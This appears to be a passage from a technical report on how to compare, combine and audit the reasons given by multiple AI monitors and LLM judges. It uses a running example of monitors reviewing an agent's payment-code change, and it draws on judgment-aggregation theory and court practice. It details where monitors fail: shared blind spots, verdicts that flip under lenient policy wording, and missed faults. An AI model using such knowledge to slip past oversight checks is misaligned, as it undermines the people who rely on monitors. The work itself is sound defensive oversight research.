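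Small differences between numbers are also hard to detect. Shergadwala found that software could separate "155" from "156" only if it treated texts as different whenever their similarity fell below 0.95. A threshold that strict will also mark many harmless rewordings as different. Wawer and Chudziak used a threshold of 0.72 for content moderation, which would probably have missed many small but important differences.

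A contradiction detector handles negation better. It is usually a classifier trained on natural language inference, the task used in the HANS test. The software treats two reasons as incompatible if the classifier's estimated probability that they contradict each other is above a chosen threshold.

A contradiction detector doesn't measure how much two reasons have in common. "Refunds have no upper limit" and "the code logs card numbers" are different reasons, but they don't contradict each other. The detector also makes mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used one to infer which of two AI answers a written reason favoured. On reasons written by people, it was right 81% to 88% of the time in six languages, but only 56% in Yoruba. It chose answer A for all 13 Yoruba reasons stating that answer B was the best in every respect.

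### Matching reasons step by step

A single score for a whole explanation can hide a disagreement about one step. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, June 2026) therefore compares explanations one step at a time. Its method, CARA, combines embeddings with a contradiction detector.

CARA starts with the agreement set, which contains the agents that voted for the majority answer. If fewer than two agents chose the same answer, the case gets no score. Software splits each agent's explanation into steps and scores every pair of steps from two agents:

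step score = −1 if the probability of contradiction is above 0.7; otherwise, the cosine similarity.

Each step keeps only its highest score against the other agent's steps. If *m*ₐ is the average of these best scores for agent A's steps and *m*ᵦ is the average for agent B's, then

combined score = (*m*ₐ + *m*ᵦ) / 2.

Wang and Yang add 1 to each pair's score and divide by 2, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, then average over all pairs in the agreement set.

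Keeping the best match is sensible when agents present their steps in different orders, but it can hide a contradiction. Suppose monitor A writes that the code sets no refund limit, while monitor B writes that the limit uses the wrong currency. Both add that customers could get back more than they paid. The step scores might be:

| | B: the limit uses the wrong currency | B: refunds could exceed the price paid |
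|---|---|---|
| **A: there is no limit** | −1 (contradiction) | 0.60 |
| **A: refunds could exceed the price paid** | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A's best scores are 0.60 and 1.00, and B's are 0.50 and 1.00. The combined score is therefore (0.80 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775, or 0.89 after rescaling. The contradiction does not affect this score, although at least one monitor has misread the code.

Agreeing on which step of an explanation makes a point is also harder than agreeing on whether the explanation makes it. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an LLM judge and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion. When both named the step responsible, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

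### Editing the case

All of these methods compare the reasons overseers write, which may not be the reasons that decided their verdicts. An engineer can instead edit the case and compare how each overseer's verdict changes.

In the payment example, deleting one fault at a time would reveal little, as with the redundant clues in the medical questions. A better test is to repair all five faults, then put them back one at a time and run both monitors on each version. The overlap is

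versions that both monitors flag / versions that at least one flags.

Suppose both monitors flag every version except the one with the deleted tests. The overlap is 4/4, or 1, although their lists overlapped by only 0.20. A would have objected to the logged card numbers if it had noticed or mentioned them, and the deleted tests alone weren't enough to make A flag the change. Two monitors that flag every payment file would also get an overlap of 1, so the test has to include the fully repaired version and some harmless changes.

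Random changes in the verdicts are another problem. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured them while testing how judges respond to edits. They edited the written safety policy rather than the case. Some edits changed only its wording or the position of its exceptions, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. The effect of an edit was

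excess changes = share of verdicts changed after the edit − share changed on an identical rerun.

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each of these edits, but it also changed 6.8% when rerun on the same prompt. On average, the rate after an edit was only 1.1 percentage points higher than in the rerun. Without the rerun, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges. Edits that deliberately made the policy more lenient changed far more verdicts, 32% to 71%, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

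Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of cases, but the cases on which they changed their verdicts had a Jaccard overlap below 0.20 for every pair. Weng and colleagues conclude that different judges are sensitive to different wordings. That is plausible, but rare events seldom overlap by chance. Two judges that each changed 8% of their verdicts independently would have an overlap of only about 0.04, so an overlap approaching 0.20 could mean that they share some weaknesses.

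### Comparing each overseer with itself

Low overlap between two overseers' reasons may only mean that each overseer gives different reasons when it examines the same case twice, as the models did in the medical study by Bolla and colleagues.

Reports from the same system can vary greatly between runs. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) describes ten runs of one AI research system on the same query. The median Jaccard overlap between two reports was about 0.12 for the entities they named and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. A reader who thought the reports came from ten different systems might have concluded that those systems disagreed about nearly everything.

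Shergadwala measured the same effect in judges. Four language models each checked 320 AI-written texts 90 times, at the setting meant to make their output as repeatable as possible. Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. Software then grouped the justifications by meaning and calculated the share of runs in the largest group:

| What the judges checked | Runs giving the most common reason |
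|---|---|
| The text has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career vision sounds action-oriented | 35% |
| The output has exactly the required fields | 72% |
| The text includes a specified phrase about growth | 99% |

When checking length, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. At least one count is wrong, but both support the same verdict. For qualities such as tone, the strict similarity threshold may have separated some justifications that differed only in wording. The share also depends on the number of runs. For the word count, it was 33% with five runs and 21% with thirty, partly because one run out of five is already 20%.

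It would therefore make sense to report three figures for any two overseers, each averaged over repeated runs: the overlap of A with itself, of B with itself and of A with B. Researchers don't yet do this routinely, although it requires only repeated runs. Ten runs of each monitor on the payment change would give 45 pairs of lists from A, 45 from B and 100 pairs with one list from each. If A's lists overlapped with each other by 0.25 on average and B's by 0.22, an overlap of 0.20 between the two monitors would be little evidence that they reason differently. If those first two figures were 0.80 and 0.90, the same overlap of 0.20 would be strong evidence.

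*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) shows how such a baseline can change the interpretation. A language model extracted the legal issues from tax judgments twice, and an expert compared the two sets. The two sets matched with an F1 of 78.3%, where F1 combines the share of each set that appears in the other. The model's agreement with human annotators was between 72.7% and 83.6%. Since the model differed from people about as much as it differed from itself, its differences from them aren't good evidence that it understood the law differently.

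An overseer's consistency across runs doesn't show that it is right. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge marked passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. Its markings from repeated runs matched each other with an average F1 of 0.78, but the F1 for exact matches with human markings was only 0.08 for the Hausa stories and 0.07 for the amaXhosa ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun on JudgeBench, yet changed 37% of them when the two answers swapped places.

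In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then to check whether it had that property. Models that agreed more often with their own earlier output also tended to reproduce more clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This correlation across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose a monitor for consistency alone.

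### What debate does to agents' reasons

Wang and Yang developed CARA to study groups of AI agents that answer medical questions together. In their example, three agents all recommend atropine for a patient whose heart is beating too slowly, but for different reasons. One says that atropine stimulates beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase.

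These explanations are incompatible, and only the second is right. A drug that inhibited the enzyme would tend to slow the heart further, so an agent that believed the third explanation might give dangerous advice on a related question. A vote would still count all three agents as supporting the correct drug. This illustration doesn't show how often agents reason this way.

In the main experiment, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered questions from two medical tests, 500 from MedQA and 499 from MedThink-Bench. Each copy first answered alone, then read the other two responses and answered again. Wang and Yang compared this ordinary debate with a grounded debate protocol, which makes the copies write in a fixed format. Each copy must state its claims separately and support each one with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. During the debate, it must also say whether it agrees with,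 disagrees with or extends particular claims by the others. It may change its answer only if it finds an error in its own reasoning or sees better evidence.

| Test and type of debate | Contradiction rate, before → after | Similarity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary | 0.104 → 0.035 | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedQA, grounded | 0.117 → 0.098 | 0.835 → 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary | 0.144 → 0.054 | 0.801 → 0.769 |
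| MedThink-Bench, grounded | 0.137 → 0.127 | 0.836 → 0.914 |

After ordinary debate, the detector found fewer contradictions, but the agents' explanations had become less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They think agents removed disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones, and sometimes adopted an answer without the reasoning for it.

The evidence for this is weak on MedQA. Similarity fell by only 0.014, and the combined score after debate was not significantly different from that of agents that had never debated. The decline was clearer on MedThink-Bench, where questions had more possible answers. A smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B showed an even larger decline.

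The fall in contradictions also depends on which questions CARA leaves out. It excludes any question on which no two agents give the same answer. Of the 500 MedQA questions, two were excluded before ordinary debate and 76 (15.2%) after it. These were probably harder questions, where contradictions may be more common. When Wang and Yang assumed that every step in the excluded cases was contradictory, the rate after debate rose from 0.035 to 0.182. This is higher than the 0.108 for agents that only voted, so the result reversed.

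This assumption was deliberately extreme. For debate to have had no effect, about half of the steps in the missing cases would have to be contradictory, roughly five times the usual rate. When the researchers assumed that the missing cases had the same rate as agents that only voted, the overall figure was 0.046. Debate therefore probably reduced the contradictions that the detector could find, but by an uncertain amount.

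Contradictions hardly affected the combined score. Before the ordinary MedQA debate, the similarity of 0.801 rescales to 0.90, close to the combined score of 0.895. If a tenth of the steps had kept a best score of −1, the combined score would have been about 0.81. Most contradictions seem to have dropped out of the score, as in the payment example, so the published contradiction rate was probably calculated another way.

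### How well the scores match human judgement

Three people with medical training rated 50 pairs of explanations from the agreement set on a scale from 1 (misaligned) to 5 (nearly identical). Their ratings were close to one another's, with rank correlations of at least 0.93, but their average rating correlated at only 0.26 with the combined score. Similarity alone correlated slightly better, at 0.31, so there is no sign that adding the contradiction detector helped.

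The correlation is low partly because the sample covers a narrow range. All 50 pairs had combined scores between 0.76 and 0.98, and people also rated most of them highly. Human ratings averaged 4.00 for the third of pairs with the lowest combined scores, 4.65 for the middle third and 4.71 for the top third. CARA may therefore identify some poorly matched explanations without ranking the others reliably. With only 50 pairs, though, a correlation of 0.26 is barely distinguishable from zero.

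Another test suggests that a high score doesn't mean much by itself. The combined score was between 0.83 and 0.95 for pairs of agents that had chosen different answers, because their explanations used much of the same medical vocabulary. GPT-4o gave these pairs only 2 or 3 out of 5. Wang and Yang point out that they designed CARA for agents that agree on the answer, but agents with opposing conclusions can still score 0.90.

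### Whether a shared format raises similarity

The grounded protocol raised similarity substantially, but agents that follow the same template may use similar wording even when their reasoning differs. Some of the increase appeared before the agents had read one another's work. On MedQA, the format alone raised similarity from 0.801 to 0.835, about 30% of the total rise to 0.912.

To check whether the template's labels were responsible, Wang and Yang deleted the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" where they served as labels and recalculated the scores. The protocol's advantage over ordinary debate shrank by only 6% to 10%. This rules out the labels as the main cause, but the protocol also makes agents discuss one another's claims. An agent that writes "I agree that kidney function is normal" makes its text more similar to the other agent's, whether or not it used that fact to choose its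 answer.

A comparison with explanations by medical experts is more informative, since the experts didn't use the template. Agents that had debated under the protocol covered 85.6% of the experts' points, compared with 80.2% after ordinary debate and 88.8% for agents that only voted. The protocol seems to have prevented part of the loss of coverage from debate, but it didn't improve on independent answers.

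Accuracy didn't improve either. On both tests it was 2.4 percentage points lower than for agents that only voted, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents' agreement is also weaker evidence once they have read one another's work, because their errors are less likely to be independent. A developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore compare the reasons agents gave before the debate.

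### Whether raters agree on what a reason was

Every method that uses written reasons needs a person or model to interpret them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, November 2026) tested whether different raters would interpret the same text alike. The study concerns the causes of mistakes in mathematics, but sorting overseers' reasons into categories poses much the same problem.

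Twelve models solved mathematics problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 was the inspector. It judged whether each answer was correct and looked for evidence of particular kinds of failure, including "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers independently judged 179 of the solutions.

On whether the answer was correct, the people and the inspector had a kappa of 0.932. On compositional collapse, for the 142 solutions that the people considered wrong, kappa was only 0.093:

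| | People: collapse | People: no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector: collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Inspector: no collapse** | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 solutions, or 50.7%, when chance would have produced 45.7%.

People could apply the category fairly consistently, so its vagueness wasn't the main problem. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language judge the same solutions. On the 121 that received a definite answer both times, the two groups of people had a kappa of 0.659.

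Beesetty then gave the inspector the instructions the people had received. On the 106 solutions with definite labels, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, nearly as high as the agreement between people. The model was the same, so most of the earlier disagreement came from its instructions. The original prompt had a broader definition, which included parts of a problem the model had invented, and asked for evidence of every kind of failure. The people had a narrower definition, an example and one yes-or-no question.

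The experiment varied these factors together, so it can't show which one mattered. Both groups of people also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. Still, two monitors with different prompts could appear to reason differently only because one prompt defines "data leak" more broadly. A fair comparison would give both monitors the same definitions and examples.

Agreement between people is also a useful standard for judging a model's score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies this standard to verdicts, calling a judge human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. The inspector's 0.636 looks good compared with the human figure of 0.659, although it would look mediocre compared with a perfect score of 1.

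### The order of the categories

The original inspector found evidence for more than one kind of failure in 775 of 1,546 wrong answers, or 50.1%. Software gave each answer a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Compositional collapse was first in that order and was the most common failure in all twelve models.

Beesetty ran the tests for failure types in all six orders that could affect the result. The share of failures labelled as compositional collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order. When the test for "reasoning drift", in which a late error spreads through the rest of the solution, came before the test for collapse, the most common failure changed in eleven of the twelve models.

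The same thing could happen with the payment change. If a monitor's note mentions both the missing refund limit and the logged card numbers, the note's label depends on which category the software tests first. Two monitors with identical notes would seem to disagree if the software used a different order for each. Recording every category that has evidence avoids this.

Faulty test problems caused part of the remaining gap between the inspector and the people. Overall, the inspector reported compositional collapse 1.81 times as often as the people did. Much of the excess involved the Bengali and Chinese versions of a problem about dogs and spotted puppies, which left out that 702 of the 900 puppies had spots. Models that reasoned correctly from the text answered 11%, but the reference answer was 89%, and the inspector usually reported that these models had dropped a detail that their version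 didn't contain. Without those two versions, the ratio fell to 1.17.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Mikhailov and colleagues show that reasonable measures can also rank the same judges differently. In their November 2026 study, people read 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages, chose the better answer on five criteria, such as truthfulness and safety, and explained each choice. Twelve LLM judges did the same task, and the researchers scored the judges' explanations in several ways.

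The table gives the results for three of the judges, with each one's rank among the twelve:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording shared with the human reason | 28.5 (3rd) | 29.0 (1st) | 28.6 (2nd) |
| Coverage of the human reason | 36.4 (2nd) | 39.3 (1st) | 32.6 (joint 3rd) |
| Contradiction of the human reason (lower is better) | 12.5 (12th) | 9.6 (joint 8th) | 6.6 (1st) |
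| Reason supports the judge's own verdict | 86.9 (1st) | 70.9 (8th) | 76.2 (3rd) |

Coverage is the average probability that the judge's explanation implies each sentence of the human one. Gemini came second on coverage but contradicted the human reasons more than any other judge. This may be because it made more specific claims, which can either match or conflict with what a person wrote, though the study doesn't test this.

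Across all twelve judges, the ranking by shared wording had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ranking by how often a judge's reasons supported its own verdicts. That isn't surprising, since a judge can argue clearly for the wrong answer. When a judge disagreed with the human verdict, its reason still supported its own verdict about two-thirds of the time. By contrast, coverage had a correlation of 0.83 with whether a judge's reason supported the answer the person preferred.

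A developer therefore has to choose a measure to suit the purpose. Coverage is more relevant to whether a monitor overlooks faults that people notice, and contradiction to whether it misreads the code. Neither measure is well tested, because the researchers didn't check the scores against human judgements. Each comparison also used only one human reason, so a good reason that differs from it can go without credit, as with rationale consistency. The researchers say that deciding whether two free-text explanations share reasoning remains an open problem.

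### Checks before trusting a score

Before using any of these scores to compare overseers, a developer should:

- Test the measure on reasons with a known relation, including rewordings, negations and reasons taken from unrelated cases.
- Run each overseer several times on the same cases and report its overlap with itself.
- Have two people compare a sample of the reasons, and give the software's raters the same definitions and examples.
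- Change the order of the categories, and count how many cases fit more than one.
- Count the cases that the measure leaves out, and recalculate the result under unfavourable assumptions about them.
- Read the cases behind any one-sided difference, in case the fault lies in the test.

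## Combining verdicts and choosing what people review

A developer who knows how much several overseers' reasons agree must still combine their outputs into one decision and choose which cases a person will check. Developers usually combine verdicts by counting votes, but a majority of overseers can agree on a verdict without agreeing on any reason for it.

Suppose the online shop's rule is to block a change if refunds have no upper limit or if the code logs card numbers. Monitor A finds only the missing limit, monitor B finds only the logged card numbers, and a third monitor, C, finds neither.

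| | No refund limit? | Logs card numbers? | Block the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitor B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor C | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | No | No | Yes |

Every monitor applied the shop's rule correctly to what it found, but the outcome depends on what they vote on. If they vote on the verdict, the shop blocks the change by two votes to one. If they vote on each fault and the shop applies its rule to the results, the change passes, because two of the three vote that each fault is absent.

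Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) discusses a case in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges therefore accept each point, but only one finds the defendant liable.

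Under the shop's rule, any majority that agrees on a particular fault will also vote to block. Voting on verdicts therefore blocks every change that voting on reasons blocks, plus some that a majority votes to block without agreeing on a reason.

Overseers can reach a unanimous verdict without sharing a reason for it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They think it worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the measure, even though each condition has majority support. Similarly, three monitors could all vote to block, each because of a different fault that the other two reject.

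### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. They considered any rule that turns the members' answers to a set of related questions into answers for the whole group, and asked for three things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of answers, provided that each member answers every question, avoids contradictions and accepts whatever follows from its answers.
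- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each one depends only on which members accept it, in the same way every time.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete, free of contradictions and logically closed. This holds for any group of two or more, as long as the questions include two independent points and one that depends on both.

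The payment example shows why. Exactly two monitors accept each of these statements:

- Refunds have a limit (B and C).
- The code logs no card numbers (A and C).
- The change has at least one of the two faults (A and B).

A rule that treats all monitors equally and all statements equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them implies that neither fault is present but at least one is, and rejecting them implies that both faults are present but neither is.

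A developer therefore has to give something up. They can stop treating the questions alike, either by having the monitors vote only on the faults and deriving the verdict from those votes, or by having them vote only on the verdict. They can also let one monitor or a person make the final decision.

A third option is to leave some questions open. With *k* questions, the panel never contradicts itself if it accepts a statement only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it. Here *k* is 3, so a statement needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three members must support it. The panel then reaches no decision on this change and has to pass it to someone else.

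Majority voting also works if the members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of each statement are all on one side of its opponents. List and Pettit describe this pattern. Monitors would fit it if they differed only in strictness, so that each found every fault that a more lenient one found. With an odd number of monitors, the majority's answers would then always match those of the middle monitor, and the shop could run that monitor alone and get the same decisions.

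### Whether to vote on verdicts or reasons

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the accuracy of the two kinds of vote. In their example, a university should give a lecturer tenure only if their teaching and research are both good enough. Each voter judges each point correctly with the same probability, independently of the other voters.

Voting on reasons was always at least as likely as voting on verdicts to reach the right verdict without a mistake on either point. If only the verdict mattered, voting on reasons was usually better, but voting on verdicts could do better when there were few voters, they were unreliable, and candidates seldom met the standards. In such cases, voters often correctly reject a candidate despite misjudging one of the points.

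The shop's rule is the mirror image, since a change passes only if it has neither fault. Suppose three monitors each judge each fault correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The model then gives these results:

| Faults in the change | Blocked by a vote on verdicts | Blocked by a vote on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 20% |
| One | 93% | 91% |
| Both | 99.5% | 98.9% |

If 1,000 of 10,000 changes each have one fault and the rest have none, voting on verdicts catches about 25 more bad changes but wrongly blocks about 885 more good ones. Most of the additional blocks come from monitors that each reported a different nonexistent fault.

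The result is different for monitors that often miss faults but seldom report ones that aren't there. Suppose each monitor finds a real fault 60% of the time and reports an absent one 1% of the time. Voting on verdicts then blocks 93% of changes with both faults, compared with 88% for voting on reasons, and both methods wrongly block less than 0.2% of good changes. When two such monitors name different faults, there is a good chance that both are real.

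Bovens and Rabinowicz treat a wrongful block and a missed fault as equally bad, but a shop that handles card numbers might not. They also mention an advantage of voting on reasons that is unrelated to accuracy. It puts the group's reasons on record, so people can challenge them. An engineer who disagrees with a block would know which finding to dispute.

### How courts record their reasons

Many appellate courts handle the problem partly by requiring a majority for the outcome of a case but accepting a plurality, the largest group short of a majority, for the reasoning (Levmore, *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities*). The parties need an outcome immediately, while the reasoning mainly affects later cases.

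In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that when no single reason for a decision has the support of five justices, later courts may follow the position of those who supported the outcome on the narrowest grounds. The case concerned an earlier obscenity ruling whose standards had never had the support of more than three justices at once. A lower court had apparently concluded that those standards never became law, and the Supreme Court disagreed.

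The Marks rule works best when one reason implies another. Suppose monitor A objects that no refund has a limit, and monitor B objects only that refunds to gift cards have none. A's objection implies B's, so the panel can record the missing gift-card limit as a shared objection. But if one monitor objects to a missing limit and the other to logged card numbers, neither objection is narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) reports that lower courts have sometimes struggled with the rule, and that the Supreme Court later called it "more easily stated than applied".

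Courts can also record which judges support each part of the reasoning. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. All six agreed that the power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to tax them. Three also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. The other three thought the ordinary tools for interpreting a law were enough.

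The justices voted six to three on the outcome of the tariff case, but The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps among them. Anyone applying the decision can treat its reading of "regulate" as the majority's view, but not its section on major questions. A panel of monitors could keep a similar record by listing which monitors support each fault alongside the final verdict.

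The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended what he calls incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on an outcome but not on the theory behind it. People may agree to protect an endangered species, some because they believe they have duties to nature and others because the species might yield new medicines. They can act without first settling a deep dispute, and those who lose a particular case don't have to be told that their basic convictions are wrong.

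The second benefit matters for people who have to keep living and working together, which monitors don't have to do. The saving in time still applies to monitors, since a shop can block a dangerous change before anyone works out which objection is more serious. But agreement without a shared reason gives little guidance about the next case, such as a new version that corrects only the refund limit.

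Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges first take a "metavote" on whether to count their votes on the outcome or their votes on each issue. They would consider, among other things, whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are. A developer faces the same choice, and should make it before seeing the monitors' votes. Otherwise, someone who wants to release a particular change could pick whichever method passes it.

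### Sending cases to people

A developer can also use agreement on reasons to decide which cases a person should review. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose a default action for each of the four combinations of verdict and reason:

- **Same verdict, similar reasons:** accept the verdict automatically.
- **Same verdict, different reasons:** accept the verdict automatically, but keep all the explanations.
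- **Different verdicts, different reasons:** look for more context or hold another round of discussion.
- **Different verdicts, similar reasons:** send the case to a person.

The last rule is based on the idea that agents who describe a comment similarly but reach different verdicts are probably weighing values differently, and more information won't resolve that difference. Other considerations can override the defaults. For instance, a case with a high risk of harm goes to a person even if all the agents agree.

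Wawer and Chudziak tested whether the four groups mean anything by comparing them with human disagreement in a collection of comments that several people had rated for hate speech. They measured this disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the spread of the ratings. They have published three versions of the experiment, starting with a workshop study, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*. The October 2026 version is the 1,000-comment experiment described earlier.

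| Agents' verdicts and reasons | Workshop study (600 comments) | June 2026 (600 comments) | October 2026 (1,000 comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, different reasons | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Same verdict, similar reasons | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Different verdicts, different reasons | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Different verdicts, similar reasons | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

People disagreed least about the comments on which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons. This fits the idea that a verdict is more secure when several lines of reasoning support it. The order was the same all three times, but the results aren't independent because they all came from the same collection of comments and the same five perspectives.

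The results for agents that agreed for similar reasons are a problem for the proposed defaults. Wawer and Chudziak treat such agreement as the most straightforward case for automation, yet in all three versions people disagreed much more about these comments than about those where the agents agreed for different reasons. In the two smaller studies, the level of human disagreement was closer to that for comments that split the agents than to that for comments where they agreed for different reasons. The group had only 23, 24 and 41 comments in the three versions, so its averages are uncertain. Still, these results don't support giving it less human attention than agreement for different reasons.

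One possible explanation, which the studies don't test, is that each agent writes the routine justification for its own perspective when a comment is easy, but all five discuss the same feature when a comment has a striking one. Similar justifications would then be a sign of a difficult comment.

The evidence for separating the two groups with different verdicts is also limited. In the workshop study, the difference between 0.76 and 0.81 was not statistically significant. The gap was larger in the October version, but in all three, the main difference is between agreement for different reasons and all other cases.

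### How well the routing works

In the October version, Wawer and Chudziak tested whether the four groups could be used to identify the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most. They chose the similarity threshold using 200 separate comments and then kept it fixed. F1 combines the accuracy of the flags with the share of cases found.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| The four combinations | 0.59 |
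| A classifier trained on 200 comments with human ratings | 0.56 |
| Difference between the justifications alone | 0.51 |
| Variation in meaning across ten answers | 0.51 |
| Split in the agents' votes alone | 0.50 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one agent | 0.49 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.47 |

The trained classifier had a slightly higher AUC (0.73 compared with 0.72 for the four combinations), so the two methods were about equally good. The advantage over comparing justifications alone was similar when the researchers replaced GPT-5.4-Nano with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3. When all five agents had the same instructions, the advantage disappeared and F1 fell to 0.50. The method is therefore unlikely to help a developer who runs several copies of one monitor with a single prompt.

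In the June results, 200 of the 600 comments counted as having high human disagreement. Routing by the four combinations found 84.5% of them, but only 40.1% of the comments it flagged were in that group. At those rates, a person would review about 421 comments to find 169 of the 200. Comparing only the justifications would find 183 but require about 527 reviews. The F1 score was 0.548 for routing by the four combinations and 0.503 for comparing only the justifications. Reviewing all 600 comments would have scored 0.50.

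According to the workshop study, the simpler method is preferable when missing a contested comment is worse than an unnecessary review. That may be true, but a team that can review 527 of 600 comments could probably review them all.

There are two more basic limits. Each panel used a single model with five assigned perspectives, so its members probably shared many blind spots. If all five misunderstood a slang term, they could still give five different reasons for the same wrong verdict. The target was also human disagreement, not correctness. A comment that everyone rated the same way would count as needing no review, even if all the agents had judged it wrongly. This target is sensible for hate speech, where people may reasonably disagree. But the shop needs to know whether the fault in the payment code exists, and disagreement between engineers would be only a rough guide to that.

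The length of a model's reasoning is another possible signal. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that models wrote longer chains of thought on the kinds of moderation decisions that people found difficult, and suggests using length to select cases for review. The study covered only one moderation task. The signal may also weaken as models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

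### Working out a review queue

A review policy can depend heavily on the source of the monitors' mistakes, as the earlier probabilities for two flags show. If both monitors flag 1,000 changes and their errors are independent, about 877 of the changes are bad and 123 are good. Suppose an engineer has time to review 200 of them and wants to find as many false alarms as possible.

Reviewing 200 flags chosen at random would find about 25 false alarms. If the monitors pick their false reasons at random, false alarms are more common among the flags with differing reasons, and reviewing 200 of those would find about 40.

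Suppose the monitors share a cue that makes their reasons match on 80% of false alarms, as in the earlier example. People who review 200 flags with differing reasons would then find only about 11 false alarms, fewer than if they chose flags at random. The last column of the table adds the earlier assumption that the cue also makes the monitors raise more false alarms together, so that 413 of the 1,000 flags are false.

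| Flags the engineer reviews | False reasons at random | False reasons match 80% of the time | The same, with more shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 25 | 25 | 83 |
| 200 with differing reasons | 40 | 11 | 44 |
| 200 with matching reasons | 5 | 37 | 106 |

Which kind of flag people should review depends on whether reasons differ more often on false alarms than on true flags. In this model, that means whether they differ on more than half of the false alarms. The developer therefore has to calibrate the policy on labelled cases, meaning flags that someone has already investigated and marked as true or false.

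A random sample of 200 flags can be enough to tell whether the monitors share the cue or pick their false reasons at random. It would contain about 25 false alarms, and the monitors' reasons would differ on about 5 of those if they shared the cue and about 22 if they picked at random. Smaller differences need much more data, because a rate near 50% estimated from 25 false alarms has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 false alarms, or about 800 investigated flags.

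The pattern may also change when the shop adopts a new coding agent or updates a monitor. A developer can check whether the policy still works by continuing to choose some reviews at random. When false reasons are random, picking 50 of the 200 reviews at random and the other 150 from flags with differing reasons lowers the expected number of false alarms found only from about 40 to 36.

But finding false alarms may not be the best use of the engineer's time. With the original rates and independent errors, 1,940 out of 10,000 changes get a flag from just one monitor, and 320 of those are bad. If the shop blocks only the changes that both monitors flag, reviewing 200 single flags would stop about 33 bad changes, while reviewing 200 double flags with differing reasons would release about 40 good ones. A shop that fears leaked card numbers more than delays should probably review the single flags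 first.

Reviewing 200 changes that both monitors passed would find only about one bad change. The shop still needs to sample some of them, because otherwise it would never discover a fault that both monitors consistently miss.

### Three ways to use the reasons

A developer could require a shared reason before the system acts automatically. If the monitors' false reasons are random, the system would automatically block 451 of the 1,000 double-flagged changes, and only 12 of those would be good. The other 549 would go to a person, although most of them are bad. If the monitors share a cue, the system would automatically block 537 changes, of which 99 would be good, a higher error rate than if it blocked all 1,000. The requirement is even less suitable for passing changes, because differing reasons can give more assurance than a shared one there.

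The developer could instead have each reason checked as a separate claim. For the payment change, an engineer or a program would look for the refund limit and then for code that logs card numbers. One confirmed fault justifies the block, however many monitors missed it, so the majority paradox doesn't arise. It also doesn't matter whether the stated reason was the one that led to the monitor's verdict, since the check is on the code.

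In the model with one true fault, at least one monitor identifies that fault in 798 of the 1,000 changes. Each change needs at most two checks. The remaining 202 changes have no confirmed reason and need a full review, because 79 of them are bad in a way that neither monitor identified. Releasing a change just because both stated reasons were false would be a mistake about 39% of the time.

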